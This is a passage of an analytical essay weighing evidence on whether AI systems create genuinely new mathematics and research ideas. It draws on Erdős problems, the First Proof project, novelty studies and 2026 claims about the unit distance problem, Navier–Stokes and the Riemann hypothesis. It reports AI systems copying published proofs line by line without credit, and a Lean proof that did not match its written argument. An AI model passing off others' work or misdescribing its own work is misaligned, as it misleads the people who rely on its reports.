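Later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, together found the same equation. Someone then noticed that it was nearly identical to a problem from a 2012 test used to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A commenter on a forum about that test had called the problem "too easy". The systems may all have found the equation because it is simple enough for any good solver to find, or because they had learned it from the same web pages.

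Two other cases are clearer. For problem 1089, Aletheia's reasoning never mentioned the 1981 paper but repeatedly mentioned its sequel, so the team thought subconscious plagiarism very likely. For problem 935, a mathematician had posted the same construction in a comment on Bloom's site on November 20, 2025, after the model's training data ended. Aletheia did not open the page, according to its logs, so it must have found the construction without that comment. However, the team considered the argument well known to experts.

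A proof checker can't show whether a proof is new. In a Lean proof, a computer checks that each step follows from the ones before and that the last step is the stated theorem, so a proof copied from a 1981 paper passes as easily as an original one. The computer also can't check whether the theorem answers the question Erdős had in mind, and 50 of Aletheia's 63 mathematically correct answers addressed a different one. If all published mathematics were in Lean, a program might search it for an earlier version of a theorem, but only a tiny part of the literature was in Lean when Feng's team did the audit.

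### How often a new result turns out to be old

In January 2026 Kevin Barreto, a mathematician who also worked on the audit, announced that Aristotle had solved Erdős problem 728. The forum user KoishiChan, who had often found older solutions to problems AI had supposedly solved, searched for one and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first recognized case of an AI system solving an Erdős problem by itself with no known earlier solution, but concedes that nobody can prove that no earlier solution exists. Barreto stressed that the argument closely follows earlier human work. The result therefore counts against the copying version of the recombination claim but not against the no-new-ideas version, which allows systems to apply known methods to new questions.

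The mathematician Terence Tao set up a wiki to track such results. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counted its entries up to the end of June 2026. In at least 57, AI had solved all or part of a problem with little human help, and nobody had found comparable earlier work. In at least 24 others, someone later found comparable earlier work. So about three in ten of the results that first seemed new were already at least partly in the literature, and the share can rise as people keep looking. An older solution does not always mean that the AI repeated it. For problem 281, the AI's argument was different from the published one.

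A larger search gave a smaller share of new answers. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) reports on an AI system that went through open problems in papers on Banach spaces, a kind of space that can have infinitely many dimensions. It produced 126 full solutions that might be new. For another 140 problems the answer was already in the literature, and for 116 more the literature implied it. Two thirds of the answers were old, even though experts had listed all the problems as open. Specialists still need to search further to confirm that the other 126 are new.

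These figures describe large batches of mostly neglected problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which introduces a collection of the hardest-looking open Erdős problems, agrees that many of AI's solutions were simple changes to well-known techniques, applied to forgotten questions. But it lists three clear exceptions, including the unit distance problem.

### Problems with unpublished answers

Researchers can avoid the search for old solutions by using problems whose answers nobody has published. In the First Proof project, mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that they have already solved. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe giving ten such problems to four AI systems in May and June 2026. They had asked the contributors not to discuss the problems with any AI system unless its provider kept no record of the conversation.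 They also dropped two candidate problems after early tests found published results that led quickly to the answer.

Two or three expert referees graded each solution without knowing which system had written it, and commented on whether its ideas were new. Together, the four systems solved seven of the ten problems with at most minor errors. On three problems, AI systems produced new arguments that differed from the human solution. One of these arguments, about equations that describe random processes, impressed the referees.

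Richard Schwartz, who contributed Problem 2, had already solved a similar problem in print. Three systems solved Problem 2, all by adapting his published proof. Several of the solutions followed his earlier paper line by line, even using the same letters as labels, and did not cite it. The organisers wrote that a human who submitted such a solution would face a charge of plagiarism. In general, the systems did best on problems whose structure resembled published results, as the mild form of the familiar-task version predicts.

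So the same systems copied one argument and invented another in the same week. Anyone who read only the solutions to Problem 2, or only those to the random-process problem, would have drawn the wrong conclusion about AI in general.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that in the project's third batch, released in October 2026, a system called ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Those scores measure correctness, and a new proof of someone else's theorem is not a new concept. Abouzaid and his co-organisers said in June that they had no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can come up with interesting conjectures, definitions or frameworks, which the no-new-ideas version says AI cannot produce.

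### Are AI research ideas new?

A research idea is harder to judge than a proof because nobody can check whether it is correct until someone tries it. The two best-known studies of AI research ideas seem to contradict each other.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 researchers in language technology to write one project proposal each. On the same topics, a system using Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated thousands of ideas and picked the best. Another program rewrote all the proposals in the same style so that reviewers could not recognize the AI's writing. 79 researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing which came from the AI. On a ten-point scale, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but the difference could have been due to chance.

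The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed their idea only in the top 43% of all the ideas they had ever had. The reviewers agreed with each other 56% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, told 13 experts to assume that an AI proposal was plagiarized and to search for the source. The experts examined 50 documents. Most were proposals that Gupta and Pruthi had generated with Si's software, and the rest were examples that earlier projects had published to show what AI could do. Whenever an expert reported heavy borrowing, Gupta and Pruthi asked the source paper's authors to confirm it.

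The source authors confirmed that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) copied a method outright or took a large part of it from two or three papers without credit. Including cases in which the source authors could not be reached raises the figure to 36%. Two of the four examples that Si's team had published were among the confirmed cases. One proposed building a "resonance graph" to measure the uncertainty in a language model's answer. Every part of the method matched a 2023 paper, which called the same object a "weighted adjacency matrix".

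The two studies measured different things, so both results can be right. Si's reviewers spent about half an hour on each proposal and scored how new it seemed. Some looked for earlier work (80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers), but an idea will seem new to a reviewer who has not read the paper it came from. This gives an advantage to a model that was trained on far more papers than any reviewer has read and that describes their ideas in new terms. Gupta and Pruthi's experts were looking specifically for ideas taken from existing papers and reworded.

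Their method has the opposite weakness, because people who expect plagiarism may see it where there is none. In four cases the source authors thought an expert had overstated the similarity by at least two points on the five-point scale, and Gupta and Pruthi corrected the scores. More importantly, their experts did not examine any proposals written by people. Researchers also reinvent existing methods without knowing it, so this study does not show whether 24% is much higher than the human rate.

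A follow-up to Si's study supports the more sceptical reading. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned AI and human ideas, and reviewers scored the finished projects. Novelty scores for the AI ideas fell by about one point between proposal and project, while those for the human ideas barely fell, according to figures in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). The researchers had changed only details of the experiments, not the ideas themselves, so the AI ideas seem to have looked newer as proposals than as finished projects.

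Some newer studies still rely on expert scores without a search for sources. For example, in *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026) had six experts score research plans from five AI systems, and two of the systems averaged 4.17 out of 5 for novelty. These scores show only that the plans seemed new to the six experts.

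### Ideas that people published later

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, checked novelty against later papers instead of asking for opinions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 generate 3,000 research ideas from 30 recent AI papers. For each paper, they collected related work from before March 2026 and follow-up papers from after that date, which was later than the end of the model's training data. Another model then found 407 ideas, about 14%, with at least one contribution that appeared in the later papers and none that appeared in the earlier ones.

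The model could not have copied these ideas from the papers that later contained them, but it could have found them in a source outside the collection. A language model also assigned the labels, with only a small check by people. And if a model and a group of scientists reach the same idea within months of each other, the idea is likely to be an obvious next step. The result is therefore good evidence against the claim that AI only copies, but weak evidence about whether it can produce new ideas.

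The same study tested the automatic novelty checks that developers build into AI research systems. Liu's team rewrote 95 published papers as 380 disguised proposals, then ran each check with the original paper available and again without it. The check from Si's system caught all 380 proposals, but it also rejected 359 of them when the original was missing, along with 96% of the ideas that people later published. Another check rejected nothing. A new tool that compares each claim in a proposal separately caught 97% of the disguised proposals and wrongly rejected only 1.5% of the later-published ideas. Liu's team built that tool, and the model that made its final decisions had also written the disguised proposals, so it needs an independent test. But the failure of the older checks is reason enough to doubt an AI research system's own assessment that its ideas are new.

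### Better stories that are more alike

Researchers usually compare AI output with earlier work, but AI does less well when they compare its outputs with each other. Si's system generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. Gupta and Pruthi found that the titles of AI proposals were more tightly clustered than the titles of human papers on the same topics.

Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found a similar pattern in fiction in 2024. They asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and some could ask for up to five. Other people rated the stories by writers who could get five ideas about 8% higher for novelty than those by writers who worked alone, and the less creative writers gained most. But the stories written with AI help were more similar to one another than those written without it.

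Most later studies have found similar results. In 2025 Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed several brainstorming experiments and found that people using ChatGPT produced a less varied set of ideas in 37 of 45 comparisons. Asked to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, nine ChatGPT users independently named theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle". But in an experiment by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues, with more than 800 participants, people who saw many AI ideas among other people's ideas produced a more varied collection, although their individual ideas were no more creative. The narrowing may therefore depend on whether everyone asks the same chatbot the same question.

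The sameness may come from post-training rather than recombination. In a 2023 experiment by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, essays became more alike when people wrote them with a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human feedback, but not when they used the base model. If rearranging training data caused the sameness, essays written with the base model should have become more alike too.

### Can anyone test a claim of novelty?

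Mossel argues that claims about AI discoveries are not yet scientific, because a scientific claim must be one that evidence could refute. When a company announces that its model has reasoned its way to something new, outsiders can't search the training data for it. Even if they could, they might miss the result because it appears in another language or formulation. Companies also keep updating their models, so nobody can repeat the experiment. They seldom publish the failed attempts or the whole conversation, which would show how much the human contributed.

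He also describes how an old result can be called new without anyone lying. A researcher asks the model whether a result is known, gets a reply that the model could not find it, and announces a discovery.

Mossel wants four things made public for every such discovery: the code that trained the model, the training data in searchable form, the model itself, and the full record of prompts and responses. He names IBM's Granite models as an exception to the usual secrecy because IBM has released the first three. Feng and colleagues were partly open. They counted Aletheia's failures and promised to release its unedited answers, but Gemini's training data is still secret.

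Two of Mossel's examples of doubtful novelty are Google DeepMind systems. One of them, AlphaTensor, was announced in 2022 and found ways to multiply grids of numbers in fewer steps. Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer then showed that ordinary search methods could find some of the same kinds of shortcut. In one case, AlphaTensor had cut the record from 98 multiplications to 96, and within days Kauers and Moosbauer reduced it to 95. Their work does not show that AlphaTensor's shortcuts were old, and AlphaTensor could not have copied them from papers, because it learned by playing a mathematical game.

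Mossel's other example is GNoME, which DeepMind said in 2023 had discovered 2.2 million new crystal structures. He reports that the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found many of them unstable or only trivially different from known compounds. GNoME supports his argument better than the first example does, because replacing one element in a known crystal with a similar one is recombination in a fairly literal sense. But neither system is a language model, so neither example can show that language models retrieve their discoveries.

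Mossel's argument also applies to the people he sides with. Whether a result is new to the world is a separate question from whether the model worked it out, and it does not depend on the training data. Nobody can completely prove a claim of novelty, but one older paper is enough to refute it. Feng's count fell from nine to four in this way, without anyone outside Google seeing Gemini's training data.

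Secrecy matters for the second question, and it is at least as much of a problem for people who say the model retrieved the answer. They can confirm their claim by finding the source, but if they find nothing, they can still say the source is in the part of the data that nobody can see. Unless they say what would change their minds, their claim is as untestable as the claim that the model reasoned.

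Dates can settle whether a model could have seen an answer in training, without any disclosure of its training data. Contests held after training ended are useful for this reason, as are Problem 935, the First Proof problems and ideas that people published later. Without such dates, a hidden source, such as a forgotten remark in a 1981 paper, is quite a likely explanation when hardly anyone has worked on the problem. It is much less likely for a famous problem that specialists have been trying to solve for decades, because one of them would probably have noticed the answer.

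## Solutions to famous open problems

A famous unsolved problem has no published solution for an AI to retrieve, so when an AI solves one, the question is what it built the solution from. Mathematicians have answered this most fully for the unit distance problem, which an OpenAI model settled in May 2026.

### The question and Erdős's grid

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points spaced one unit apart in a row make eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing makes twelve.

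With many points, it pays to make the grid finer, so that points several steps apart are also one unit apart. If neighboring points are 1/5 apart, a point three steps across and four steps up from another is exactly one unit away, because

(3/5)² + (4/5)² = 1.

A point well inside this grid has 12 others at distance one, compared with four in the plain grid. A spacing of 1/65 raises the number to 36, but a finer grid needs more points to cover the same area. Erdős showed that a spacing that balances these two effects gives about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs at distance one, where *C* is a constant. Because *C*/log log *n* shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points.

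Erdős conjectured that nobody could do much better, and eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof. Most specialists believed him. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, where *δ* is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that *δ* could be 0.014.

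OpenAI had been testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, and the model produced the proof in one attempt. Nine mathematicians, including Sawin and Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, checked and simplified it. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains their version and their personal reactions.

### How the construction works

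Mathematicians describe Erdős's grid with the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The number *a* + *bi* stands for the point *a* steps across and *b* steps up. In this system the prime 5 factors as (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). The two factors are mirror images with the same length, so dividing one by the other gives a number of length one:

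(2 + *i*) ÷ (2 − *i*) = 3/5 + (4/5)*i*.

This is the three-across, four-up step in the finer grid. Every further prime that factors in this way supplies more steps of length one.

The model kept this idea but replaced the Gaussian integers with much larger number systems:

1. Take a number field, which consists of the ordinary fractions together with some added roots. The field's degree is how many ordinary fractions it takes to specify one member. If the added roots are √5 and *i*, the degree is 4, because every member has the form *a* + *b*√5 + *ci* + *di*√5.
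2. Read each member in several ways. Swapping √5 for −√5 everywhere leaves the rules of arithmetic intact, so each member of this field stands for two points in the plane, one per reading. The fields in the proof have degree 2*f* and give *f* readings. Writing the *f* points side by side makes one point in a space of 2*f* dimensions, and there the field's version of whole numbers forms a lattice, an evenly spaced grid.
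3. Shrink the lattice, keep only the points whose every reading lies within a fixed distance of a center, and then discard all the readings but one. This projects the lattice onto the plane, and no two points land in the same place.
4. Find numbers that have length one in every reading. Adding such a number to a lattice point moves it exactly one unit in each reading, so the old and new points are also one unit apart on the plane.

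Suppose there are at most *A*ᶠ points and at least *B*ᶠ pairs, and that *A* and *B* stay the same as *f* grows. Then

number of pairs ≥ (number of points)^(log *B* ÷ log *A*).

If *B* is larger than *A*, the exponent is a fixed number above 1, and Erdős's conjecture is false.

Making *B* that large requires a great many numbers of length one. In the simplified proof, they all come from one prime, such as 101, which factors in the chosen fields into *f* mirror-image pairs. For each pair there are *k* + 1 ways to choose how many copies of each partner to use, so there are (*k* + 1)ᶠ products. But the prime factors in these fields are ideals, which are sets of numbers that behave like factors, and a product of ideals may not correspond to any actual number.

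Ideals fall into a finite number of classes, *h*, and two ideals in the same class differ only by a factor that is an actual number. By the pigeonhole principle, at least (*k* + 1)ᶠ ÷ *h* of the products must share a class. Comparing those products gives actual numbers, and dividing each number by its mirror image gives a number of length one.

The argument could still fail if *h* grew too fast as the degree rises. A theorem that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in the 1960s gives "towers" of fields whose degree rises without limit while a measure of their complexity stays below a fixed value *r*. In these fields *h* is at most *r*²ᶠ, so a large enough *k* outweighs it. In the mathematicians' worked example, *r* is 510,510 and the extra exponent is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but it does not shrink as the number of points grows.

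### Which parts were new

Most of the parts of the proof already existed. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used the pigeonhole idea in work on the classes of ideals, but they needed only one number from it, while the model's proof needed a great many. Golod–Shafarevich towers are standard tools, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had already built some with infinitely many suitable primes. Other mathematicians had used such towers to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres densely.

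The new step was to let the degree of the number field grow without limit in a problem about the flat plane. Codes and sphere packings already involve many dimensions, so high-degree fields are a natural choice there. Sawin explained why an expert would probably have missed this step in the plane. The obvious way to generalize Erdős's grid is to pick one number field and let the region of points grow. Every field then gives exactly Erdős's bound, so the choice of field seems not to matter. The model instead kept the region fixed and changed the field.

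Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample himself, using fields of bounded degree. He had considered letting the degree grow but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. In its reasoning, the model wrote that a very high degree might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

Experts described the proof differently. Arul Shankar wrote that it showed AI models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. They agree on the facts but differ on whether an unexpected use of known tools is an original idea. If so, the proof refuted in May the version of the recombination claim that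 says AI has no new ideas. Otherwise, the proof is consistent with that version, though it is far more impressive than the successes its defenders usually have in mind.

### Would experts have found it?

Bloom listed what a person would have needed to find the construction: serious time on the problem, a willingness to disprove what Erdős believed, faith in other number fields, and enough knowledge of the relevant theory. Few people met all four conditions, but the model did. Bloom was less surprised once he learned the result was a counterexample, since a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed powerful new geometric tools.

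Melanie Matchett Wood thought the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's. But nobody had a reason to bring them together. Tsimerman warned that it is always tempting to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers first thought OpenAI's model had proved the conjecture, and spent an evening wondering whether it might soon be all over for mathematicians. He was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it. He suggested measuring a proof's difficulty more exactly, by how much information an expert would need, as hints, to reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, he thought the list of hints would be fairly short. The first would be to look for a counterexample, and a later one would be to try fields of growing degree. He guessed that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's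 proof of a related conjecture about distinct distances would need a much longer list, because several of its ideas had no obvious connection to the problem.

On this measure, originality is a matter of degree, which fits the evidence better than a yes-or-no answer. Gowers did not expect people to keep their advantage for long. He bet that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than expected.

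Daniel Litt, who also checked the proof, told Scientific American that the model "got lucky" in finding a case where experts had missed something. He guessed that such cases were "actually not that rare". The magazine reported that language models still could not produce genuinely new, groundbreaking ideas and could only search the literature for such cases.

A second system then repeated the discovery. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that runs many copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, has them criticize each other's proposals, and carries failed attempts forward. With no internet access, it went through 15 rounds of exploration and wrote a 22-page draft with the same central design as OpenAI's solution. The researchers ran this test after OpenAI published its solution, and they present the result as a draft that pursues the bound, not as a checked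 proof. Still, the rediscovery makes luck a less likely explanation and supports Wood's view that the solution was within reach of anyone who combined the right existing knowledge and persisted.

Wood also objected that the model's paper did not credit closely related ideas in the literature. She said it would be professional malpractice for a human to know those results and leave them out. The systems that adapted Schwartz's published proof in the First Proof project also did not credit it, but they had taken the whole argument. Here the uncredited material was a set of tools, which none of the earlier papers had applied to this question.

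### The rest of the 2026 record

The unit distance proof is unusually well understood. For most of the year's other famous results, it is less clear how much people contributed or whether the method was new.

| When | Result | What people contributed | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Primitive-set problem | An amateur entered the question | Unlike the one specialists had used |
| May | Unit distance problem | OpenAI supplied the question | Known tools and one new step |
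| July | Jacobian conjecture | Levent Alpöge worked with Claude; extent unclear | Unclear |
| July | Attack on the HAWK signature scheme | One researcher worked with Claude | Unclear |
| September | Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI started its agents after hearing rumors of other work | Disputed |
| October | 377 results from OpenAI | Mostly a single prompt each | Unclear for most |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge guided Claude for months | Perhaps new, but not yet understood |

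A primitive set is a set of whole numbers in which none divides another. A problem about such sets had been open for 60 years when Liam Price, an amateur, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only its statement. Specialists had followed Erdős in treating the problem with probability theory. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that the model took a different route and proved the result in less than a page. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, called it a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea of a book in which God keeps the most elegant proofs. A model that followed the pattern of earlier papers would have started with probability, so this result is strong evidence against the stitching version. It is weaker evidence against the no-new-ideas version, since a new route can use known mathematics.

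The Jacobian conjecture had been open since 1939. It says that if a function made of polynomials moves the points of a space around and scales volume by the same amount everywhere, another polynomial function can undo it. On July 19 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, presented a counterexample in three dimensions that he said he found using Claude Fable 5. Anyone can check the counterexample by calculation, but the calculation does not show how he and Claude found it. Lin and colleagues point out that Claude-assisted results like this one differ so much in human involvement and disclosure that it is hard to isolate what produced them.

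HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures, had withstood two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher for 60 hours, found an attack that effectively halved the scheme's key strength. No one had published such an attack before. The finding is strong evidence against the copying and familiar-task versions of the claim, but an attack can succeed by combining known techniques.

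### Navier–Stokes and the possibility of unpublished sources

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth flow can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in a finite time, was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved that such a breakdown can happen. The system's agents took about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean.

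Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems for almost a year with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) summarizes Buckmaster's complaint. The pair had a breakthrough on August 15. OpenAI says it started its agents after hearing rumors on September 1 that two Millennium Prize problems had been resolved. Buckmaster learned that OpenAI's team was using a similar approach and asked whether its model had trained on the drafts he and Alpöge had been putting into Codex. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he says it did not answer the question about training. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett) reports that OpenAI has denied all the allegations.

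An open problem can have unpublished partial solutions that a model might conceivably have been trained on. Outsiders can't rule this out in this case, but nobody has shown that it happened.

The two teams' methods are easier to trace. The pair's September results covered fluids pushed by a smooth outside force. In a post that day, Tao (2026) explained that the results extended an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which builds a solution by repeatedly adding small, rapid ripples that the slower flow then amplifies. By November Alpöge and Buckmaster had removed the outside force, again with heavy use of AI. Their strategy was to compute an approximate solution that looks the same at ever smaller scales and then prove that an exact one lies nearby. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) calls this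 one of the expected paths. In both cases, people and AI took known methods further than anyone had before.

A Lean proof establishes its theorem even if the written proof that comes with it describes a different argument, so it isn't safe to infer the method from the written proof. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes did not correspond to its written one.

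According to Torres, the journalist Konstantin Kakaes wrote an article for *Quanta Magazine* that contrasted Alpöge's months of guided work with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that later in October OpenAI and Anthropic each said a model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size, and much of computer science relied on it.

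### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, stated by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Informally, it says that the number of primes up to *n* differs by little more than √*n* from the number expected if each number *x* had an independent 1/ln *x* chance of being prime. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it, along with a more general version. The proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, and no paper came with it.

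*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's statement about how he and Claude found the proof. Alpöge wrote that he chose to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and steered the work to the right counterpart of that setting. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

His main example concerns an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. To limit the number of solutions *N* of an equation, Stepanov built a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, *M* times over at each. (The polynomial (*x* − 2)³, for instance, equals zero three times over at *x* = 2.) A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros counted in this way, so

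*N* × *M* ≤ *d*, and therefore *N* ≤ *d* ÷ *M*.

A large *M* gives a strong limit. But counting how many times a polynomial's zero is repeated involves differentiating the polynomial, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates one repetition. For a sum over prime powers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts. Alpöge thought this one line would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs" and said there were tens of similar moments.

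The Lean and Mathlib communities (Mathlib is Lean's library of formal mathematics) confirmed within a day that the proof is correct. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, compiled all 175,187 files and had a second, independently written program check the proof, as he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge first said that a paper version would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000 (Landymore, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, so much of the original length came from the way Alpöge and Claude had written the proof.

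Experts know much less about why the proof works. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a set of links between number theory and the study of symmetry. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but the guide relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove.

### Human guidance and Lean's library

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that AI had solved the problem alone, because an exceptional mathematician had guided it for months and the work depended on Lean and on Mathlib, more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. As far as he had heard, nobody had found a new technique or concept in the proof. He compared the result to Deep Blue's victory over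 Kasparov, as a brilliant use of brute force for one special purpose.

He is right about the guidance, and Alpöge says the same. So the proof shows what Claude and an expert can do together, but not what Claude would have done alone. The objection does not apply to the unit distance problem, the primitive-set problem or most of the October results, where people supplied little more than the question.

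The point about Mathlib is a weaker defense of the recombination claim, because every mathematician builds on earlier results and Mathlib did not contain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Lean contributed more by checking each step, which provides the evaluation that Sutton says imitation lacks.

Marcus wrote two days after the announcement, when hardly anyone had worked through the proof, so the lack of reported new techniques meant little. Alpöge's description of the theta lifts is evidence against Marcus's view, though Alpöge works for Anthropic and was describing his own work.

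Buckmaster also called the Navier–Stokes result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", but he meant that machines had caught up with people. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes him while discussing whether AI might "solve" mathematics as a whole. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas the unit distance proof came from a general-purpose model, so the comparison fits the importance of these events better than it fits the machines.

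### Proofs that nobody understands

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede returned to the subject after the Riemann announcement in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof should be something people can understand, share and learn from. For most of history, proving a theorem meant understanding the ideas that make it true. A formal proof that only a computer can follow gives certainty without those ideas.

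Five days before the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) also worried that an AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Solving it had little practical value, since engineers and weather forecasters already simulate fluids well. The main value lay in the mathematics that people would develop along the way.

These are good reasons to be disappointed with 17.4 million lines of Lean, but not to think that the proof rearranges old material, because an unread proof may contain many new ideas or none. The same is true of Marcus's remark that nobody has learned a general lesson from this proof.

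The worry also applies to some of the year's results more than others. In the same post as the Riemann result, Tao noted a proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The three mathematicians relied heavily on AI, but they wrote the proof for people to read and also checked it in Lean.

### Have critics moved the goalposts?

Less than a week after the Riemann announcement, a fellow researcher told the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström that AI is of course incapable of genuine creativity, since it has never come up with a question as important as the Riemann hypothesis. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) calls this frantically moving the goalposts. He adds that AI could hardly have met the standard yet, because a question becomes famous only after mathematicians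 have spent years on it, and the best models have been capable of independent research for less than a year.

His point about time is sound, so the lack of a famous question posed by AI is not yet evidence about AI. Only some people can fairly be accused of moving the goalposts. Wolf asked for new questions in March 2025, before AI had solved any famous open problem, and he said then that answering questions was a different talent. Someone who first asks for new questions after the old ones have been answered deserves to be taken less seriously.

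### Hard problems chosen in advance

Announced successes can't show how often AI fails. Litt noted that the best independent AI results had come from attempting whole lists of problems and solving some of them. In a 2026 lecture that *FrontierMath Erdős* summarizes, Tao complained that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the cost, the number of attempts and the amount of human help.

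To deal with this, the research group Epoch AI and Bloom fixed a list of problems before testing anything. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems then open, including only those whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each of five AI systems got one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 and 72 hours. The systems had no human help or internet connection, but they had an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers from before 2023. To succeed, a system had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

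Two such solutions without any guidance would have been astonishing a year earlier, but the score also shows that a single, fairly cheap attempt fails on most hard problems. The test may understate the systems' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. Tsoukalas and colleagues had earlier run a system on a less selective list, all 353 Erdős problem statements then available in Lean, and it resolved nine.

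Even a higher score would not settle whether AI has new ideas. The benchmark's creators concede that a famous problem may be solved by a small, overlooked change to existing methods, and that experts can take a long time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one.

### New methods and new concepts

The no-new-ideas version consists of two claims, that AI cannot originate a method and that it cannot originate a concept. The 2026 results are mainly evidence about the first.

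The experts who know the proof best disagree about whether letting the degree grow was a new method or a clever use of old ones, which is a matter of judgment. The Riemann proof could be a clearer case. If Alpöge has described it accurately, Claude supplied much of the central device in a proof that mathematicians had sought for more than 150 years. That would make it hard to maintain that AI cannot originate a method. Specialists could still find the same device in an older paper, as they did for many Erdős problems, or conclude from the working record that Alpöge had nearly stated it himself. The first claim is probably false, but the evidence depends too heavily on Alpöge's account to call it refuted.

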